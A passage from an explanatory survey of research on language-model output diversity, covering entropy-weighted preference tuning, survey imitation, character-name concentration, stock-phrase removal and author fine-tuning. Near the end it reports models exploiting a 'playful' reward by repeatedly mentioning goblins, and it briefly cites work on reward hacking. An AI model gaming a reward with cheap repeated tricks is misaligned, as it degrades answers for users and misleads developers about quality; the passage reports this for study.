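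Without that influence, nothing keeps the model's text readable. When Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-1.3B, this way, its text had a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to text to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual KL penalty elsewhere.

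They then measured the distance between the tuned model's preference and the reward model's on pairs of answers. For Llama-2-7B, the distance fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57, and for OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. A smaller distance doesn't show that the output became more varied. For Llama-2-7B, the reported entropy was lower than under ordinary RLHF at every setting they tried. But the entropy figures look like averages per token, and the answers were much longer, so the entropy of a whole answer may still have risen.

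Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model's influence but weight it separately. An ordinary KL penalty gives the same weight, β, to its entropy bonus and to its preference for answers the starting model found likely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, written η here, and maximises the average of the reward plus

η · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the tuned model's entropy, and H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the tuned model's answers. The optimal model gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η). This raises the raters' odds to the power 1/η instead of 1/β, so η = 1 reproduces their split, apart from the starting model's remaining influence. The method is equivalent to ordinary tuning with an added entropy bonus of weight η − β, but Slocum and colleagues note that the bonuses they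 consider are orders of magnitude larger than those usual in reinforcement learning.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary survey about the best way to reduce income inequality. The table applies their formula to it with β = 0.1 and four answers that start out equally likely.

| η | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Lower taxes on the wealthy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
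| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01 bits |
| 0.2 | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.07 bits |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 0.98 bits |
| 1 (the survey's split) | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 1.68 bits |

Doubling the weight on entropy barely helps the minority views. To match the survey it has to be ten times the ordinary weight.

### What Soft Preference Learning achieved

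The ratio η/β works like a sampling temperature for whole answers. Raising the ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities of each next token regardless of where that token leads, so small mistakes accumulate. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of complete answers and, in theory, keeps their order from most to least likely.

Slocum and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been fine-tuned. They trained it on HH-RLHF with ordinary DPO and with a DPO version of their method, Soft Preference Learning, at ratios from 1 to 11, then collected 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. When they asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, both published DPO stories were about a Dr. Amelia and her father. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.4 changed the relative, but one story broke down into fragments of computer code. Soft Preference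 Learning at a ratio of 2 produced one story about a Dr. Alanna and her mother and another about a Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister, both in readable if somewhat clumsy prose.

The researchers paired three measures of quality with three of variety, including embedding distance and a language model's rating of how much the answers disagreed. In all nine combinations, their method gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's temperature. In six of them, it also beat every sampling method they tried. Quality fell at high ratios, and the best results came from settings between ordinary tuning and a proportional split.

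The extra variety also helped with hard maths problems when the model could try many times. With 128 attempts at the hardest school problems, the method outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach is usually right.

Most of these comparisons are with DPO, so they show that the method loses less variety than DPO, not that it makes a model more varied than it was at the start. One result also includes the starting model, a supervised model tested on factual multiple-choice questions. DPO made it overconfident, so its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. With a higher weight on entropy, the method made the match closer than it was before preference tuning, and accuracy was about the same as with DPO. This is encouraging for opinions because both tasks need probabilities spread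 in the right proportions, but survey questions, unlike factual ones, have no single right answer.

### Imitating survey respondents

A simpler approach is to train the model on people's actual answers. If 60 of 100 training examples favour the ban and 40 oppose it, the supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model favours the ban 60% of the time. This method has no β and doesn't raise the odds to a power. Skobelev and colleagues tested how well it works on real surveys.

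Their measure, the collision ratio, compares how often two answers from the model coincide with how often two people's answers do. In the town example, two residents chosen at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. For a model that favours the ban 98% of the time, two answers agree with probability 0.96, so the ratio is 0.96/0.52, or about 1.8. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied. (The ratio ignores which answer is popular. A model that opposed the ban 60% of the time would also score exactly 1.)

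Skobelev and colleagues used two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and part of the World Values Survey, covering 22 countries. In each prompt, they described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, asked a survey question, and requested the letter of one option. They read the probabilities of the letters directly from the model and compared them with the answers of real people in the same demographic group, using only groups in which at least 60 people had answered the question.

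These are the median collision ratios:

| Model | General Social Survey, before | World Values Survey, before | Election Studies, before | All three, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

Three of the four models were much too uniform at first, and training corrected this on every survey. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all the medians stayed within 10% of the human level.

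The models also learned which answers were popular. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the median distance between the model's distribution and people's fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11. Measured against respondents whose answers were not used in training, the median collision ratios ended between 1.01 and 1.05.

Small amounts of data could make things worse. Qwen3.5-2B started almost exactly at the human level on the General Social Survey, rose to 2.22 early in training and then recovered. Part of the reason may be that random errors tend to make a model look too uniform. If people split 50–50 and the model learns 60–40 in one training run and 40–60 in another, it is right on average, but in each run two of its answers match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Skobelev and colleagues checked this in thousands of small models trained on artificial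 languages, and found that a model that starts with widely spread predictions can instead end up more varied than its data.

### Why imitation should converge, and where the guarantee ends

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model's variety can be from people's. If p is the distribution of people's answers, q the model's, and C the probability that two answers coincide, then

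|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p, q)

Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing this KL divergence, so a model that imitates its examples well enough must be about as varied as they are. If the divergence is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The bound also holds when C measures the average similarity of two answers.

The bound is useful for a one-letter survey answer but much less so for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens and the bound is useless once the total reaches 1. At 0.005 per token, that happens after 200 tokens, so someone would have to measure the variety of essays about the car ban directly.

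The programming experiment tested longer answers by training the same four models on programs that people had submitted to coding contests and the contest's judge had accepted. The researchers compared the structure of programs by counting the changes needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. On the same problems before and after training, the two Gemma models' scores went from 1.04 and 1.64 to 0.97 each. The scores of the two Qwen models, which began too varied, rose from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00.

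These figures support the earlier point that imitation doesn't inherently narrow a model's output, although one Gemma model had almost nothing to correct. The starting figures for the Qwen models are less reliable because the comparison included only valid Python, which made up just 13.5% of one model's programs and 43.1% of the other's before training. The human programs had also passed the contest's tests, which the models' programs didn't have to do, so some of the models' variety may have consisted of different mistakes.

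These results don't show that preference tuning would do the same. Skobelev and colleagues split the gap between a tuned model and people into two parts. The first comes from imperfect training and can shrink with more data. The second is the difference between the training objective's optimum and people's answers, which more data doesn't reduce. In supervised fine-tuning on people's answers, the optimum is those answers, so the second part is zero. With preference tuning on the same residents' ratings at β = 0.1, the optimum in the town example is 98% for the ban, and better data would only bring the model closer to that figure.

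Skobelev and colleagues call the four models "base models", but the models' developers had already tuned them to follow instructions. Training on surveys may therefore have restored variety that the earlier tuning had removed. The models were also trained on other people's answers to the same questions, so the results don't show whether a model trained on one set of opinions becomes suitably varied on another. Skobelev and colleagues do cite work by Xie and colleagues in which training one model on 1,000 survey records made its answers to other surveys more realistic overall.

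### A varied crowd or one changeable person

A model can match a population's spread of answers without answering as individual people do. A resident who opposes the car ban today will probably oppose it tomorrow, but a model that draws its answer at random might not. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) therefore measures variation both within a person and between people.

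One of their tasks used an earlier experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later chose again. One person's two choices were usually closer together than the choices of different people. The researchers had language models answer similar questions as 150 simulated people, which they created by writing persona descriptions or raising the temperature. In another task, they asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and estimated whether the simulated people shared a single concept of each.

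The study compared five pairs of models, each pair having one model with preference tuning and one without. No model reached the human level of diversity, and the preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts. In four of the five pairs, the feedback came from AI models instead of people, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of human graders.

The survey results of Skobelev and colleagues don't show whether a model combines opinions the way real people do, because each prompt contained only one question. A model could give the right spread of answers on gun control and on welfare separately, but still pair those answers in unrealistic ways.

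### Offering graders different answers

Graders can only reward the answers they see. If a model writes four nearly identical answers, a grader who wants something different still has to choose one of them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model only ever writes secular replies, nobody can learn about that difference from the ratings.

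Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. For each request, they chose among a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B and three answers that the researchers had selected to differ in values. Most sets of answers contrasted either traditional with secular values or self-expression with "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Both contrasts come from research on world values.

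In every country, people's average choices varied widely and centred near "balanced". Twenty-one language models then answered the same requests. In English, the models' answers almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

The spread among people may be partly noise. The design suggests that each person made only about seven choices on each contrast. If everyone had chosen among the three selected answers at random, about a quarter would still have averaged below 0.3 or above 0.7 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1. But averaging can also hide variation, because a person who chose a strongly traditional answer half the time and a strongly secular one the other half would look balanced.

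To get more varied candidates, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. Sampling at higher temperatures didn't reliably have this effect.

They then trained each model to favour one of the four values, using either ordinary or deliberately varied sets of answers. With ordinary sets, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original only about half the time, the rate expected by chance, even when the candidate answers came from 21 different models. With varied sets from a single model, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

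GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred answers in this experiment and scored the results. The survey shows that people use the choice when they get one, but nobody gave ordinary sets to one group and varied sets to a comparable group to see how their choices differed. The experiment also tested whether a model could learn a particular value. A model that always gave traditional answers would do very well on that test, but it would be no more varied than one that always gave secular answers.

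The researchers used the varied sets to build a public collection of ratings called Community Alignment, with about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the opening request of each conversation, people chose among three deliberately varied answers and a default one. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 requests, whereas two well-known earlier collections have one rater per request. The median person also made 67 comparisons. Researchers can therefore check whether someone who rejects the majority's choice does so consistently, which would help separate real disagreement from carelessness.

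Pooling remains a problem even when the candidates are varied. If a developer turns all these choices into one reward and tunes with a small β, the formula again favours whichever answer scores slightly higher. The collection records who made each choice, so a developer could instead train a model to adapt to each user. Two people who asked about their loss might then get different replies, even if each would get much the same reply every time.

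## Removing machine-sounding prose

Sounding like a machine and lacking variety are different problems, though people who complain about one in chatbots often complain about the other. A story sounds machine-made if it resembles what chatbots usually write more than what people write, whereas a model's stories are varied if they differ from each other. *Generative AI mode collapse* treats the two as one problem, in which a loss of variety makes a model's outputs start to sound like "AI slop". A model that calls every heroine Elara has both problems. Training it to call every heroine Gertrude instead would make it sound less like a chatbot, but its stories would be no more varied.

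To learn whether removing a stock name or phrase has made a model's writing more varied, we need to know what the model writes instead.

### Banning Elara

Character names are easy to count. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measured what happens when models can't use the names they use most. They had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given things in a fixed order, shown to the model as pictures or as a list of words. Each model wrote about 200 stories for each of eight ways of choosing names.

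When a model could name its characters freely, it gave its favourite name to 21% of them on average. Parents' choices are much more varied. In the French stories, 16.6% of the named characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of French babies born in 2020.

The researchers' measure, the Slop Ratio, is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i occurs c_i times among N characters, the ratio is

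SR = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over all the names. To measure displacement, they split this sum into two parts. The known part covers names that the model already gave to at least 2% of its characters when it could choose freely. The emergent part covers every other name.

Suppose five of ten characters are named Elara and the other five all have different names. The ratio is (5 × 4)/(10 × 9), or 0.22, and all of it is known. After a ban on Elara, three of the ten are named Hemlock and the other seven all have different names. The ratio is now (3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 0.07, and all of it is emergent. The concentration is still 30% of what it was before the ban, but someone who counted only Elaras would conclude that the ban had worked perfectly.

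These are the real averages for four of the methods:

| Method | Known | Emergent | Total | Share of the commonest name | Real names, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 21% | 52% |
| Ban on the 20 commonest names | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 8% | 20% |
| Reviewer that asks for rewrites | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 5% | 38% |
| Running count of names | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 3% | 44% |

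(The column for real names gives the share of characters in the English stories whose first name appears in a US register. The other columns leave out one model that rarely names its characters.)

Mozo Quesada and colleagues listed each model's 20 most common names in the prompt and told it not to use them. Concentration in the banned names fell by 0.068, and concentration in new names rose by about 0.012, roughly 18% of that drop. The researchers write that the new names "concentrate just as heavily", which is true of a few models but not of the average. If all the probability had moved to the next most common name, about 21% of characters would still have the top name, instead of 8%.

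However, the Slop Ratio makes the displacement look smaller than it is, because it roughly squares each name's share. Halving a name's share therefore cuts its contribution to about a quarter. The five most common names before the ban accounted for 46% of characters, and the five most common under the ban accounted for 23%. By that count, half of the concentration remained, mostly in new names.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Google's Gemma 3 27B went from using the name Tiber 68 times to using Hemlock 44 times and Fitzwilliam 36 times, and its ratio fell by two-thirds. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rarely named anyone until it was given a list of forbidden names. It then used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times, and its ratio nearly tripled, although the earlier ratio was based on only about 30 characters.

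The ban pushed models towards invented names in every language, and in German the share of real names fell from 43% to 9%. An invented name like Zorvath sounds almost as much like a machine's choice as Elara. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help either. The Slop Ratio rose in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was small enough to be due to chance.

### Keeping count

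The most successful method, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues call speculative naming, uses a running count instead of a fixed list. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program looks up how often each name has occurred in the model's ordinary stories and in the current run. It then chooses the most likely set in which every name has a frequency below 2%.

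The placeholders and the five proposals alone cut the Slop Ratio by 89%, and adding the count brought the reduction to 95%. The count mattered for names that the model kept overusing. Without it, one Qwen model named 9% to 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories. With it, Elara soon dropped out, and the next most common name, Kaelen, stayed at 4% to 6%.

The count works, as constant re-rating by graders would, because the penalty changes when the habit changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies a similar idea during training, adding penalties to the reward as new faults appear. For creative writing, a penalty from step 10 covers dialogue that only sounds profound, and one from step 50 covers sentimental epilogues that continue long after the story has ended. The method was still adding penalties at step 85, which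 suggests that new habits kept appearing. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* rewards variety of names directly, and also tests a version that keeps the number of names near its usual level, so that the model gains less by using unusually many or few.

More varied names don't make the rest of a story more varied. In the name study, the share of distinct word pairs hardly differed between methods. The five things that each story had to include seem to have increased variety more. When 15 of the models wrote without them, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.27 to 0.31, and an instruction to avoid clichéd names barely changed that similarity. The researchers didn't test the running count without the five things. The format of the five things also made a difference for one Qwen model, which had a Slop Ratio of 0.135 when it read them as a list and 0.014 when it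 saw them as pictures.

Readers had no clear preference for the running count. Three people, including one of the study's authors, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the running count's names more natural than freely chosen ones in six of the eight pairs where they reached a verdict, but found the freely named story more creative in seven of ten. Neither result is statistically significant.

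### Why Elias keeps a lighthouse

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using bare requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including Elias, Elara, keeper and lighthouse, and half had a lighthouse in them. It isn't clear where these favourites come from.

Hamilton and Mimno then searched the published training data of Olmo 3. The name Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in recent novels, 53 times per million in the stories among Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and 2,428 times per million in the stories that the four models wrote. Fewer than 4% of the fine-tuning stories contain any of the 11 words, so a model that imitated those stories faithfully would write about Elias far less often. As with "nuanced", a general preference for typical text doesn't explain this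 well either, because the name is rare in the data that the base model learned from.

The 11 words are more common in the data for the later training stages. At least one of them appears in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This is consistent with preference tuning exaggerating a mild preference for such stories. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected answers, DPO had no obvious reason to favour them.

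Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, which are common in the fine-tuning stories, and end up with the most harmless kind of story that remains, but they leave this for later work to test. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say the study traced the pattern to the roughly 3,000 fine-tuning stories that contain the words, which is a stronger claim than Hamilton and Mimno make.

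### Training away stock phrases

Chatbots overuse certain phrases as well as names. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to remove thousands of overused words and phrases at once. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from Reddit story prompts and compared its vocabulary with that of human writing. Gemma 3 12B used the name Elara about 85,000 times as often as people do, and described hearts hammering against ribs about 1,200 times as often. The researchers compiled lists of 1,000 to 8,000 banned patterns from the most overused items.

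They first enforced these lists while the model was writing. When a banned pattern appeared, a program went back to the start of the pattern, lowered the probability of its first token and had the model generate from there again. At a mild setting, the program allows a banned word if the model has no good alternative, so an essay about tapestries can still use the word "tapestry". At full strength, this method removed every banned pattern, but it cut writing speed by 69% to 96%.

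To get around that drawback, Paech and colleagues trained the model to avoid the patterns by itself. Each time the program went back, it produced a training example. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model is about to write "Elara", the example marks "Elara" as rejected and several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", as chosen.

Their training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), works on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. It minimises

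Σ w_c · log(1 + exp(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

where the sums run over the chosen alternatives. Δ_c is the lead of alternative c over the rejected token, and m is the lead that training aims for. The weight w_c falls from 1 to 0 as the lead grows from 0 to m, so training stops pushing an alternative that is far enough ahead. Two further terms keep the logits near their starting values, with a tighter hold on tokens that the example doesn't mention.

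This can increase variety at the point where the model chooses a name. In an invented example, the model picks Elara 60% of the time and four other names 10% of the time each, so the entropy is 1.77 bits. If m is 2, training stops when each alternative is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as Elara. Elara's probability is then 3% and each alternative's is 24%, which raises the entropy to 2.14 bits. Pushing only Freya, with no stopping point, would have made Freya the new favourite, much as strong pressure makes a model adopt its rarest style.

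DPO has no such stopping point, and it raises only one alternative per example. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods on the same examples:

| Training | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
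| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed most of the stock phrases, while quality and lexical diversity changed little. It had similar effects on Mistral Small, where it removed 89% of the patterns. On Llama 3.3 70B it removed only 66%, because the researchers had to limit the training to keep the model from degrading. Only language models judged quality, and Paech and colleagues say that human raters should repeat the evaluation.

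When the researchers removed the stopping point in a separate test, 98% of the banned patterns disappeared, but the score for writing quality fell from 67.8 to 19.6.

Gemma sounded much less like a chatbot after training, but its vocabulary was about as varied as before. The diversity score is a word count, so it can't show whether the model replaced one set of stock phrases with another, or whether its answers to the same prompt became less alike.

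The name study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues gives a partial answer because it included a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. When this version could choose names freely, its Slop Ratio was 0.044, about half of the ordinary version's 0.091. Elara, which the ordinary version gave to 42 characters, fell from the second most common name to outside the top three. Tiber was still the most common, but the number of characters with that name fell from 68 to 47. At least for names, some of the probability did spread out.

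Mozo Quesada and colleagues interpret the result less favourably, saying that new favourites grew as the old ones disappeared. Their clearest example is the name Fitzwilliam, which occurred 51 times. But it became the favourite only when they also gave the trained model a list of forbidden names, and the ordinary version used it 36 times under a similar ban. They also found that FTPO halved the concentration of opening phrases in English sentences but left the favourite Spanish opening unchanged.

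### One author at a time

Another way to remove the chatbot voice is to train a model on an author's writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content.

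The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. Every training example paired a description of what happens in a passage with the passage itself. The models were trained only to imitate the passages, without rewards from a grader.

The 28 writers, along with 516 general readers with college degrees, then compared a human passage with a machine-written one without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often they all chose the machine-written passage.

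| Readers and question | Prompted chatbots | Models fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The odds ratios that the paper highlights sound more dramatic. For experts judging the style of the fine-tuned models, the ratio is 8.16. It divides the odds that readers pick the machine's passage, 0.74/0.26, by the odds that they pick the human one, 0.26/0.74. (The figures for the prompted chatbots in the table follow from the published odds ratios by the same arithmetic.)

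Fine-tuning also made the passages much harder to detect. Pangram, a program that identifies machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted chatbots' passages, 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages, and none of the human ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers after fine-tuning.

The experts' reactions to the prompted chatbots offer some support for the idea of bored graders. The experts were less likely to choose a passage that Pangram rated as more machine-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't show this dislike. The experts also agreed with each other more about which passage was better written, with an agreement score of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. So people who read and write for a living may have the taste that the argument depends on, and their agreement could make it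 easier for a reward model to learn. But the experts were comparing chatbots with skilled writers, so they may have preferred the better prose rather than disliked the machine-like style.

None of this shows that any model became more varied, because each fine-tuned model produced only one passage, and variety can't be judged from one passage. A model fine-tuned on one novelist may well write everything in that novelist's voice, which would probably be a narrower range than GPT-4o had before fine-tuning.

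A collection of such models could still have a wide range. In the identity that splits total variety into variety within a prompt and across prompts, let X be the choice of model instead of the prompt. Suppose each of the 30 models always writes in one style, and no two share a style. Then H(Y|X) is 0, and picking a model at random gives a total entropy of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. This range comes from the differences between the authors, so it doesn't require raising any single model's entropy, but someone who always uses the same model gets none of it.

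Keeping many models would be affordable. Training one and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author.

### A reward for playfulness

If imitating an author gives a model a livelier voice, a reward might too. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an unexpected side effect of trying this with ChatGPT. Users could choose among personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose instructions called for a "playful use of language". During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage this personality, and the models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins.

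OpenAI first looked into ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy answers mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all others. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words. Nobody had intended to reward mentions of creatures, but they were apparently an easy way to sound playful.

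The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. According to OpenAI, the habit could also pass from one round of training to the next, because some of the model's answers became examples to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits.

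Mentioning a goblin in an answer about a software bug is much like making a boiler the narrator of every ghost story. The goblin is surprising the first time, but the model could apparently keep earning the reward by repeating it.

OpenAI is describing its own product, and it gives relative increases without saying how common the word "goblin" was at first. It also didn't measure variety, so playful answers may have been more varied overall than plain ones, even with the repeated goblins. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower point that rewarding a lively style can create a new stock word, which then reaches users who never asked for that style.

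Fiction can have a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* discusses a complaint by the blogger Nostalgebraist that R1, a DeepSeek model, crammed its stories with flashy lines meant to impress the reader. Such a line might work on a grader who reads one story, but readers who see several in every paragraph will soon recognise the trick.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want to keep them.
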